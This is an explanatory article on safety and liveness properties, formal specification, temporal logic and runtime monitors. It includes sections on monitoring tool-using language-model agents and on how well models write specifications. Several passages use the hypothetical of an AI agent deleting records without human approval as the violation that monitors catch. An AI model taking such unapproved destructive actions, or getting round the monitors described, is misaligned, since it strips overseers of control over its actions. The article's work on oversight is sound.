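# Stating, enforcing and proving safety properties of software and AI systems

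## Safety properties, programs and proofs: the basic terms

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens while a system runs. For example, a safety property might require that two processes never write to the same printer at once, that a bank's software never pays out from an empty account, or that an AI agent never deletes a record unless somebody has approved the deletion. Much of formal verification, the field of proving mathematically that programs do what they should, deals with safety properties. They also matter in computer security, where the aim is often to stop a program just before it does the bad thing.

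Leslie Lamport introduced the term in this sense in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program gives the right answer if it stops (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Lamport was designing algorithms in which several processes run at the same time, and few of these were supposed to stop, so he generalised both ideas. Partial correctness became safety, which concerns what a program is allowed to do, and termination became liveness, which concerns what it must eventually do. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the names came from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems in which "safety" names one particular safety property and "liveness" is not a correctness property.

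### A program that reads files and sends messages

Suppose someone downloads a small program and runs it on a machine that holds private files. The program can read files and send messages. To keep the contents of the files from leaking, the machine's owner sets a rule that the program must never send a message after it has read a file. The example comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and he had in mind code that travels over a network, such as Java.

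A trace is the sequence of actions or states that one run of a system produces. One run of the program might produce the trace *send, compute, read, compute*, where "compute" stands for any action other than a read or a send. This trace obeys the rule. The trace *send, read, compute, send* breaks it at the fourth action. Traces can also be infinite, since a web server or a factory controller has no natural last step.

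One program usually has many traces, because its input and timing vary from run to run. For example, a program might ask the user for a file name, read the file if the user gives one, and otherwise send an error message. It has two traces, *ask, read* and *ask, send*, and the theory treats the program as the set of those two traces. A property is also a set of traces, the allowed ones, and a program satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is in that set. The file-name program satisfies the owner's rule, even though its code contains instructions both to read and to send.

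A trace can be defined in different ways. Schneider remarks that it could consist of actions, states or pairs of the two. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that are built on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) and can use software tools. Their traces contain the user's messages, the assistant's messages, the tool calls and the results that come back, but not the model's internal reasoning. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation of a deletion and carries it out. They check such runs against one-line rules like "a destructive action needs an earlier approval".

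This choice matters because a trace can't usefully be judged by events it doesn't record. In AgentDojo, another collection of agent runs, the recordings contain no approvals, so the condition could never hold and every action of the risky type counted as a violation.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. It need not explain how. The owner's rule is a very short specification, and a longer one might also require the program to eventually report a result.

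Some things an owner may want are not properties in this sense. The owner's main concern is that no message carries information from a file. Whether the message "meeting at noon" does so depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and that other message belongs to a different trace. Schneider therefore uses *policy* for any requirement on a system's behaviour, including requirements on its whole set of traces, and *property* only for requirements that can be judged one trace at a time. The file-and-message rule is a stand-in for the owner's wider requirement. It blocks leaks through messages, but it also forbids a harmless "hello" after a read.

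### Safety and liveness, defined

"Something bad never happens" is too loose to prove theorems about. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and the version in common use comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Write σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and σ[..i]τ for those steps followed by some continuation τ. A property P is a safety property if

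for every trace σ outside P, there is a number i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ is also outside P.

If a trace violates a safety property, it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point. The definition puts no other limit on what counts as a violation, and it need not be bad in any ordinary sense; for example, "the program never prints the letter q" is a safety property.

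The file-and-message rule passes the test. A trace that breaks it has a read at some position and a send at a later position j. Any trace that begins with the same steps, up to and including j, also contains that read and send, so it breaks the rule too.

Alpern and Schneider considered only infinite traces, and treated a program that stops as one that repeats its final state forever. Schneider's later paper also allows finite traces, which is useful for monitoring a program while it runs. This changes which sets are safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) give the example of the set of infinite traces that begin with a particular action a. If only infinite traces are considered, this set is a safety property, because no continuation can correct a wrong first action. If finite traces are allowed, it is not a safety property, because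 the empty trace is outside the set but has continuations inside it.

When finite traces are included, a safety property that allows a trace must also allow every beginning of that trace. A program that does nothing therefore satisfies every safety property that at least one trace satisfies. Lamport similarly notes in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on his specification language TLA+, that an algorithm meant to keep two processes from being in a shared section of code at the same time trivially succeeds if no process ever enters it.

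Liveness properties exist to exclude such useless successes. P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α, there is a continuation τ such that ατ is in P.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it can still happen whatever the program has done so far. Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination and guaranteed service (every request eventually gets an answer). Another example is "the program eventually sends a message", since a message may still come after any finite period without one. One has to look at a whole trace to see that it violates a liveness property.

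Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Lamport points out in the tutorial that the claim that something happens within a billion years is a safety property, because one could in principle check it by examining a finite beginning of the execution. Schneider likewise treats the availability of a shared resource as a safety property if the requirement sets a maximum wait, but not if it says only that nobody waits forever. Lamport considers the version without a deadline useful even though "eventually" can mean the end of the universe, because an algorithm that never finishes will certainly not finish in time, and working out why it must finish helps one judge how soon it will.

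Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace is allowed exactly when it belongs to both. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" splits into partial correctness (safety) and termination (liveness). Splitting a requirement can also reveal a constraint that its wording hides. Suppose the downloaded program must send at least one message and must never send after a read. The obvious split is into the owner's rule and "eventually sends a message". A program that starts with a read has violated neither part yet, but it has already failed, because any message it sends later will violate the rule. The requirement therefore implies that the program must send a message before its first read.

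In Alpern and Schneider's construction, the safety half is the smallest safety property that contains all the allowed traces. Here it forbids both sending after a read and reading before the first send. The liveness half then only has to exclude runs in which the program never reads or sends.

The theorem on its own has limited significance, since the same paper shows that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states. The division into safety and liveness is useful because the two kinds of property are proved differently. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

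### "Safe" in the everyday sense

Safety in this technical sense differs from what a patient means by asking whether a treatment is safe. "The patient is never harmed" is worded like a safety property, but it becomes one only when someone defines "harmed" in terms of what the trace contains.

A record of what happened may not be enough to establish whether a system caused harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an AI system that reads brain scans and is more accurate overall than human doctors. It misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree on every event, and even that a human would probably have caught the tumour. They can still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient, because the hospital compares the outcome only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which it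 considers the best policy available. The paper proposes that an event causes harm when it causes an outcome worse than some default, and people may reasonably dispute the default. A record of events contains neither the default nor what would otherwise have happened.

An engineer therefore replaces the word with a condition that can be checked against a trace. For a pump that delivers a painkiller, this might be "the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in any hour". That is a safety property, and anyone with the pump's log can check whether a run violated it. Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee the patient's safety, because the limit may be wrong for a particular patient, and a pump that never delivers anything also meets it. Someone has to argue separately, on medical grounds, that staying within the limit protects the patient, because a proof about the pump's software can't establish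 that.

### Stating, enforcing and verifying

Writing down a safety property, such as the dose limit, is the first of three jobs. The second is enforcement, which means making a system obey the property, and the third is verification, which means showing that it does.

A monitor can enforce the file-and-message rule by running alongside the program, recording whether a read has occurred, and halting the program if it later tries to send. Schneider draws this monitor as an automaton with two states. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents by checking whether each proposed tool call, added to the trace so far, keeps the agent within its specification. Such a monitor observes only one run, up to the present. Verification has to cover every possible run, so compilers and theorem provers deduce facts about all of them from the program's text.

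Running a program many times is seldom a substitute for a proof. Lamport's reason, given in 1977, was that several processes running together have an enormous number of possible execution sequences. Two processes of twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

Success at stating, enforcing or proving a safety property does not guarantee success at the others. "Every request gets an answer within three time units" is an easily stated safety property, but Basin and colleagues show that a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, because halting the program does not stop time from passing. A proof might still establish that a particular program meets the deadline.

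A question is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a given finite trace breaks the file-and-message rule is decidable, because an algorithm can scan the trace from left to right for a send after a read. For programs in ordinary programming languages, whether a given program could ever produce such a trace is undecidable, for reasons that go back to the halting problem (whether a program ever stops). Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, warns against reading too much into such results. They rule out an analyser that is right about all programs, but not analysers that are right about very large classes of them.

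A checker is sound if it never lets a violation through, and complete if it accepts every program that satisfies the property. For example, a crude checker that rejects any program whose text contains both a read and a send is sound, because a program that lacks one of the two can never send after a read. But it is incomplete, because it also rejects the harmless file-name program. Meyer notes that soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

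Whether an analysis is "sound" or "complete" also depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the analyser is meant to warn programmers about useless code, the report is a false alarm and the analysis is incomplete. If a compiler uses the report to delete code, the same mistake makes the analysis unsound.

The owner's rule, written out in full, still fits on one line:

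in every trace of the program, no send comes after a read.

A rule as short as "never send a message after reading a file" can create a lot of work. A program whose only input is a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and the rule applies to the run that follows from each of them. The programmer also has to work out how to satisfy the rule. The program could discard its remaining messages after the first read, stop at that point, or finish all its sending before it opens a file.

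## Writing the property down without saying how to achieve it

The file-and-message rule leaves the programmer free to choose how to obey it. The newsletter essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a specification as a set of possible implementations, and any piece of code as one member of that set. In its example, a customer wants a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A web page and a phone app could both do the job, and so could two apps that round the answer differently.

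Specifications can be short partly because they leave out such choices, and partly because they can contain statements no computer can carry out. Wing points out in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* that any programming language with a precise enough definition can serve as a specification language, but not every specification language can serve as a programming language, because specifications don't have to run. For example, a specifier may write "for every x in A there is a y in B such that P holds" even when A and B are infinite, without saying how to get from x to y, as a programmer would have to.

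### Greatest common divisors, sorting and square roots

By the late 1980s some software engineers wanted specifications to be executable, so that customers could try out a system's behaviour before anyone built it. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a machine can run. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by making their examples, which are small enough to work by hand, executable.

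Hayes and Jones specify the greatest common divisor of two natural numbers roughly as follows:

D is the greatest common divisor of I and J if D divides both and no natural number larger than D divides both.

For 12 and 18, the candidate 4 fails because it doesn't divide 18. The candidate 3 divides both numbers, but so does 6, so the "there is no" clause rules out 3. The candidate 6 passes because the only common divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6. A person sees this at once, but a machine that took the clause literally would try 7, 8, 9 and every later number, and never finish.

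Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 in two steps. Dividing 18 by 12 leaves a remainder of 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6. The definition of the greatest common divisor doesn't mention remainders, so someone had to discover the algorithm and then prove that it meets the definition. It does because any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the remainder.

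Sorting has an even shorter specification:

Y is a sorted version of X if Y is a permutation of X and Y is ordered.

The claim that any list a program returns meets this condition is a safety property, of the kind Floyd called partial correctness. A program that followed the specification as instructions would try the possible orders of X until it found one that was sorted. Three items have six orders, but n items have up to n!, about 3.6 million for ten items and 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. Trying all the orders of twenty items at a billion per second would take about 77 years. Merge sort, a standard algorithm, sorts twenty items with at most 69 comparisons.

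Sometimes the easiest way to specify an operation is through its inverse. Squaring a whole number is easier to describe than taking a square root, so Hayes and Jones define the integer square root R of I by the condition

R² ≤ I < (R + 1)².

For I = 20 the answer is 4, because 16 ≤ 20 < 25. The condition lets anyone check a proposed answer with two multiplications, but it includes no method for finding one. Trying 0, 1, 2 and so on always works, though it can take more than four billion attempts for a 64-bit number.

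### Leaving the implementer free

Suppose a program must sort records by a numerical key, and its input is (2, b), (2, c), (1, a). Two outputs satisfy the specification, since either of the records with key 2 may come first. Insertion sort keeps such records in their original order and quicksort may not, but both are acceptable. Hayes and Jones worried that an executable specification would produce one particular output, which implementers might then take as a requirement. Wing calls such unnecessary constraints implementation bias. Her example is a specification of a set that keeps track of the order in which items were added, although users of the set can't observe it. Such a specification favours an implementation as a list and rules out more suitable ones.

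Fuchs's answer was to use a logic language, in which a program describes a relation and the machine searches for all the values that satisfy it. His sorting specification produces both outputs. He also took a specification of how to update a text file and ran it backwards to find the edits that turn one file into another. When the old file contained the same line twice and the new file contained it once, he got the two expected answers (delete the first copy, or delete the second) and three more that deleted both copies and added one back. The extra three satisfy the specification, but a customer might well want to exclude them, and running the specification is a good way to discover them.

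However, listing every acceptable result soon becomes impractical. Twenty records that all share one key have 2.4 × 10^18 acceptable orders. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) recommends executable specifications for testing real code, but warns that this is tricky when the specification allows several outcomes, because the execution has to explore all of them. For sorting, a tester can easily avoid this by checking whether the real program's output is an ordered permutation of the input.

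### A specification that no program meets

Hayes and Jones also wanted a single notation for problems that computers can solve, problems they can't, and problems whose status nobody knows. *Unimplementable specifications* (2021), a set of university course notes, gives the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. The function HALTS receives one file containing a program and another containing that program's input. It must return true if the program eventually stops on that input and false otherwise.

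This specification is precise and consistent. Every program either stops on a given input or doesn't, so every pair of files has exactly one correct answer. But a classic proof shows that no program can give the correct answer for every pair.

No program can meet the specification of HALTS, but some specifications that look equally hopeless can be met. *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) offers, for fun, a specification of a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If the program only has to print "true" or "false", one of two one-line programs meets the specification, but nobody knows which one.

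### Generate and test, with added bounds

Fuchs's general method is generate and test, in which one part of the specification generates candidates and another tests them. To make the specification of the greatest common divisor executable, he replaced "natural number" with "natural number up to I", where I is one of the two inputs, because no positive number has a divisor larger than itself. For 12 and 18, the machine tries each number up to 12, and for each common divisor it looks for a larger one, again only up to 12. It finds 6 and stops. For the least common multiple, he used the product of the two numbers as the limit, so for 12 and 18 the machine searches up to 216 and finds 36.

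Fuchs kept the definitions almost word for word and didn't have to invent any algorithms. Speed was a secondary concern, but he also describes how to improve it. For instance, the machine can generate the first two items of a permutation and, if they are out of order, skip every permutation that starts with them.

Fuchs wanted specifications to be executable mainly because no formal method can check whether a specification matches what the customer had in mind. People have to rely on inspection, reasoning and trying things out, and he didn't want to give up any of these. One of his own examples supports him, perhaps unintentionally. Hamming numbers are the natural numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The sequence is infinite, so he added a limit and printed the Hamming numbers up to 20, starting with 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8. By the definition, the list should also include 1, which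 has no prime factors. His translation had changed the specification slightly, and the printed list makes the change easy to spot.

But the bound in the greatest-common-divisor program comes from a theorem about divisors that is not part of the definition, so someone has to know the theorem and apply it correctly. Fuchs's bound is wrong, for example, if zero is a permitted input. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and 18 is 18, and a search that stops at 0 will never reach it.

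Hayes and Jones doubted that specifiers could always find such a bound. Fuchs granted that this may be hard, and suggested starting with an educated guess and raising it automatically when the search fails. This works for the integer square root, because a limit that is too low produces no answer, which triggers a higher one. It doesn't work for a clause that begins "there is no", because a limit that is too low can produce a wrong answer without any sign of failure. With a limit of 5, the search for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 returns 3, because it finds no larger common divisor up to 5. HALTS has the same problem. If the machine answers "false" for every program still running after a million steps, it will be wrong about a program that stops one step later.

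Fuchs's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He claims only that "constructive" specifications can be made to run, meaning those that don't assert that something exists without showing how to find it. He therefore objects to Hayes and Jones's specification of an approximate square root, which accepts an answer a for the number x if

there is a real number r such that r² = x and |a − r| < 0.01.

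A little algebra turns this into a test for proposed answers, although in his view it can't be used even for that. No machine can search through all the real numbers, but for any a above 0.01, the condition is equivalent to (a − 0.01)² < x < (a + 0.01)². The answer 1.41 passes for x = 2, because 1.96 < 2 < 2.0164. As with the bound on divisors, a machine can use the specification once a person has supplied some mathematics.

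The two sides were closer than their titles imply. Hayes and Jones conceded that it is difficult to relate a specification to what users need, and Fuchs conceded that executability does little to help verify an implementation. They disagreed about whether to restrict the specification language. Hayes and Jones seem right, since a restricted language excludes HALTS and the approximate square root, and a specifier with an unrestricted language can still run whatever parts of the specification are executable. Gravell and Henderson (1996) took a similar middle position in *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful*, after executing the published specification of a commercial software package to validate it.

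### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

It is easy to leave something out of a short specification. Suppose the sorting specification requires the output to be ordered but doesn't require it to be a permutation of the input. A program that returns the empty list for every input would satisfy it, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. A verifier would accept the program, and the proof that it meets the specification would be valid.

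Adding requirements one at a time doesn't help much. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If every item in the output must also occur in the input, the program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input excludes all of these, because each value must then occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. The formula for the approximate square root, as Fuchs prints it, has a smaller gap of the same kind. It accepts −1.41 as a square root of 2, since r may be negative.

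A specification can also be too strong. If "ordered" means that each item must be strictly smaller than the next, the input 2, 2 has no acceptable output.

Many specifications have two parts, a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must then meet. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the mistakes a specification can contain with a program that looks up a number in a sorted list and returns the leftmost position where it occurs, counting from zero. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the correct answer for 20 is position 1. A postcondition that only requires the number at the returned position to be 20 would also accept position 3.

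A precondition, by contrast, weakens the guarantee when it is too strict. If it requires each number in the list to be strictly larger than the one before, the proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers. The program could crash on every such list and still pass verification.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct. Its instructions tell the models to check, after writing a specification, whether an incorrect implementation could still satisfy it, and to strengthen the specification if so. For example, an incorrect sorting program could satisfy "the output is ordered" by always returning an empty list.

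### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write specifications for people who have never learned a specification language. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter essay from March 2026, reports that 4 percent of the specifications on GitHub written in TLA+ contain the word "Claude", the name of Anthropic's model. The author, a TLA+ expert, was not impressed by the specifications beginners get from these models.

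In one project, the specification defined an import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned imports or the data is signed. The property to be checked was that an import is not permitted when the policy disallows unsigned imports and the data is unsigned. This follows from the definition, so the check could never reveal a problem in the system's design. According to the essay, the models mostly write obvious properties like this one, and seldom write subtle ones that fail because of timing or bad behaviour spread over several steps. The essay also describes an expert who used a model to produce a much better property, that a read never returns a version of the data older than one already committed. But he was already skilled at writing specifications, and his system had a complete specification in another language.

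Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. They asked six models to write a precondition and a postcondition, but not the program itself, for each of 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They then ran the specifications, as Fuchs had recommended, by compiling each one into ordinary code and testing it on concrete inputs and outputs, some of which it should accept and some reject. The compiler handles "for all" and "there exists" only over limited ranges, so Fuchs's bounds are needed here too. This restriction seems to have been a modest handicap, since for at least 86 percent of the tasks, one or more of the models wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test.

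The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 57.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent, and the three open models on 21.5 to 25.5 percent. These scores date from May 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

Many of the tests that a specification should reject came from contestants who had designed inputs to break one another's programs. Without any "should reject" tests, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent. So on almost a fifth of the tasks, its specification accepted all the good examples but also accepted at least one bad one.

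Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. This is some evidence that stating a problem is not always easier than solving it, at least for a model that has presumably seen far more Python than formal logic.

Specifications of larger systems can be even harder. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) had models write specifications in JavaScript and compared them with recordings of real systems. On two tasks, all 40 specifications passed every check. On Etcd Raft, which keeps several servers in agreement, a handwritten specification passed, but none of the 20 that models wrote in one attempt did.

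Another difficulty arises when the model sees the program that its specification is supposed to test. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, and gave models both the program and an English description of what it should do. Verification against a faithful specification should fail when the program is wrong, but some of the models' specifications let wrong programs pass, either because they were too weak to expose the error or because the model had copied the error into them. For example, if a program returns the rightmost position instead of the leftmost, a model might write "returns the rightmost position", and the program would pass verification. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. A method that reasons about the program in plain English, without formal proof,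 was better at predicting whether programs met their requirements.

Researchers have also tried using models to catch such errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. To make the check more independent, Amster and Baker's *claimcheck* (2026) has one model translate the formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compare the translation with the request. This should help catch properties that are narrower than the user wanted, which are easy to miss in formal notation. But *FCP* (2026) finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model may be a less independent reader than a second person.

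Researchers also risk underrating the models. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) argues that researchers who accept a specification only when a verifier can complete a proof with it will reject good specifications just because their proofs are difficult. It recommends checking specifications against test cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

### When stating the property is the hard part

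Specification looks easy in the classic examples because they use mathematical terms, such as "divides", "prime" and "permutation", whose exact meanings everyone accepts. A payroll system has no such vocabulary, and its specification has to cover tax bands, rounding, sick leave and corrections to last month's pay. A precise version may be as long as the program. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) makes this case against people who hope to generate software from specification documents, and calls it a misconception that such documents are simpler than the code.

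That seems largely right for complete specifications of everyday software. Wing observed that specifiers can't realistically anticipate every situation a system will run in, and that they usually develop a specification gradually as the customer's requirements change. Fuchs noted that user interfaces need very detailed specifications, and that some requirements, such as ease of use, can't be formalised. Stating the property may become a larger share of the work as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues argue that as models get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck moves to turning what people want into the right formal specification.

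The objection is weaker against a single safety property, because forbidding one thing doesn't require describing the whole system. "No send comes after a read" is one line whether the program has a hundred lines or a million. The hard part is choosing a property that captures what the owner cares about, which can be very hard when the concern is harm in the physical world.

If a delivery robot must never injure a pedestrian, an engineer has to replace the harm with something the log records, as with the painkiller pump. The engineer might write "the robot never moves faster than half a metre per second while its sensors report a person within two metres". This rule doesn't protect a person the sensors miss, or someone who trips over the robot while it is standing still, and whether it prevents injuries in other cases depends on assumptions about brakes, pavements and people. The engineer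 could add a clause for each case, but would still have to decide whether a bruise counts as an injury, and whether the robot has injured someone who was hurt after stepping into the road to avoid it.

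## What "not" and "or" do to a safety property

"The program never reads a file" is a safety property. Its negation, "the program reads a file at some point", is not, because a trace with no read so far could still contain one later. A single "not" can therefore change which proof method applies and whether a monitor can catch violations. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) gives another reason to know which kind of property a sentence states. Proofs of liveness often have to assume that no process waits forever for its turn, while proofs of safety never do.

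### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds a few operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It usually treats every trace as infinite. A formula is true or false at each moment of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first moment.

| In words | In symbols | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
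| next p | X p | p is true at the following moment |
| always p | G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| eventually p | F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p until q | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that |
| p unless q | p W q | p U q is true, or p is true forever |

Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. Sistla also writes "unless" as U, which most other papers reserve for "until".

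The file-and-message rule becomes G(read → G ¬send), where a → b is short for ¬a ∨ b. One of Sistla's examples is ¬alloc W request, which means that a system never allocates a resource before somebody has requested it. If nobody ever makes a request, the system satisfies this formula by never allocating anything. Replacing W with U ("until") would also require a request to arrive eventually. "p until q" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but Alpern and Schneider split it into a safety property (p doesn't fail before q comes) and a liveness property (q eventually comes).

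### Short proofs for the connectives

Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, known as a bad prefix.

If P and Q are safety properties, so is "P and Q". A trace that violates "P and Q" violates at least one of them, say P, and so has a bad prefix for P. No continuation of that prefix satisfies P, so none satisfies "P and Q" either. The same argument works for any number of properties, even infinitely many, because violating one of them violates the conjunction. "Always" therefore preserves safety, because G p means that p holds now, at the next moment, and at every moment after that.

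A trace that violates "P or Q" violates both P and Q. Suppose its first five steps are a bad prefix for P and its first nine are a bad prefix for Q. After nine steps, no continuation can satisfy either property, so those nine steps are a bad prefix for "P or Q". The same argument works for any finite number of properties, using the longest of their bad prefixes.

Negating a property swaps the traces that satisfy it with the traces that violate it. Every trace that violates "never bad" has a finite beginning that proves the violation, and that same beginning proves that the trace satisfies the negation, "eventually bad". No finite beginning can refute "eventually bad", because the bad thing might still happen later. Properties that a finite beginning can confirm but not necessarily refute are called guarantee or co-safety properties.

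The negation of a safety property is sometimes also a safety property. "The first action is a read" and "the first action is not a read" are both safety properties of infinite traces, because the first action determines whether each holds.

Joining properties with "or" is sure to produce a safety property only if every part is a safety property. Consider the rule "the agent never deletes a record, or it eventually files a report". An agent that has deleted a thousand records without filing a report has not yet violated the rule, because it could still file one. Adding the second part has turned a safety property into a liveness property. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) describes a standard hierarchy of temporal properties, in which combinations of safety and guarantee properties by "and" and "or" form a larger class called obligations.

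### An "or" with infinitely many alternatives

"Eventually p" is an infinite "or": p now, or p at the next moment, or p at the one after that, and so on. Each alternative is a safety property, but "eventually p" is not. The bad prefixes for the alternatives get longer without limit, so there is no longest one that would rule out every alternative.

The same thing happens, less visibly, with response times. For each number n, "every request gets an answer within n steps" is a safety property. Sistla writes out the case of two steps as

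G(request → (alloc ∨ X alloc ∨ X X alloc)).

Now suppose a contract says only that some fixed bound exists, without giving it. This is the infinite "or" of the rules for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The following trace violates it:

*request, answer, request, wait, answer, request, wait, wait, answer, …*

The answers come after one step, then two, then three, and the delay eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so the trace violates the contract. But no finite beginning of the trace is a bad prefix. After any number of steps, the longest delay so far is finite, and the system could answer any waiting request at once and then receive no more. That continuation satisfies the contract, so the contract is not a safety property. The original trace does satisfy the weaker rule that every request eventually gets an answer.

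In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger use a similar trace for two processes, l and r, that share a processor. In the schedule *l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …* both processes run infinitely often, but r waits longer each time. For each k, "neither process ever runs more than k times in a row" is a safety property, but "there is some such k" is a liveness property, because no finite number of scheduling decisions can rule it out.

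*From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi) says that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", even if they don't know the bound. *Finitary Languages* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2011) describes the bounded version as adding a requirement that response times not grow without limit from one request to the next.

Assuming a fixed bound on waiting time can make an unsolvable problem solvable. A classic result is that processes exchanging messages can't be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may fail and the only timing assumption is that no wait lasts forever. Alur and Henzinger show that the processes can reach agreement if a fixed bound exists, even an unknown one. So assuming that a bound exists can help in a proof, but an engineer who wants a monitor to detect a late answer has to choose a specific bound.

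### Pushing the negations inwards

A long formula can have a "not" in front of a bracket that contains several operators, which makes it hard to see what kind of property it states. Negation normal form removes this difficulty by moving every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an atom, such as "read" or "send". The rules are:

- ¬(p ∧ q) becomes ¬p ∨ ¬q
- ¬(p ∨ q) becomes ¬p ∧ ¬q
- ¬X p becomes X ¬p
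- ¬G p becomes F ¬p
- ¬F p becomes G ¬p
- ¬(p U q) becomes ¬q W (¬p ∧ ¬q)
- ¬(p W q) becomes ¬q U (¬p ∧ ¬q)

Sistla's test is then to look for F and U. If neither remains, the formula states a safety property. The test works because an atom, negated or not, concerns a single moment. Sistla proved that applying "and", "or", "next", "always" or "unless" to safety properties gives another safety property.

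Suppose the owner of the downloaded program adopts a stricter rule: if the program reads a file at any point in a run, it sends no message at any point in that run, not even before the read. In symbols this is

F read → G ¬send.

The F suggests that this might not be a safety property. Writing out the arrow gives ¬F read ∨ G ¬send, and moving the "not" inwards gives

G ¬read ∨ G ¬send.

No F or U remains, so the rule is a safety property. Its bad prefixes are the finite sequences that contain both a read and a send, in either order.

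An "until" can disappear in the same way. "It must not happen that the agent goes without approval until it deletes a record" is ¬(¬approve U delete). The rule for U turns it into ¬delete W (approve ∧ ¬delete). If each step contains only one action, this simplifies to ¬delete W approve, which means the agent deletes nothing before an approval.

A formula that fails the test may still state a safety property. For example, (¬send U read) ∨ G ¬send contains a U, but it is the definition of ¬send W read, which passes. Sistla believed that every safety property expressible in this logic has some formula that passes, but left out the proof because it was complex. Chang, Manna and Pnueli had sketched a proof in 1992, but it was so little known that *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) still listed the question as open. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety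 languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) found the same mistake in work from 2021 and gave a compact proof.

The syntactic test takes one pass through the formula. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula states a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with memory polynomial in the formula's length but is as hard as any problem solvable within such a limit. The known methods can take exponential time.

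Sistla's proof that it is this hard uses the escape clause from the deletion rule. Take any formula f and an atom Q that doesn't occur in it, and ask whether "f or eventually Q" is a safety property. If f is true of every trace, so is the whole formula, and a property that no trace violates is a safety property. If some trace violates f, the same trace with Q never happening violates the whole formula. But Q could still happen after any finite beginning of that trace, so it has no bad prefix, and the formula is not a safety property. A general test for safety would therefore also decide whether f is true of every trace, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

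Specifications are often short enough that this does not matter. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, can classify a formula by its syntax or by its meaning.

### The trap in "always p, or always q"

Schneider recommends splitting a complex security policy into simple ones and giving each its own monitor. When the monitors run side by side, any of them can stop the program, so together they enforce the "and" of their rules. This suits a policy whose requirements must all hold.

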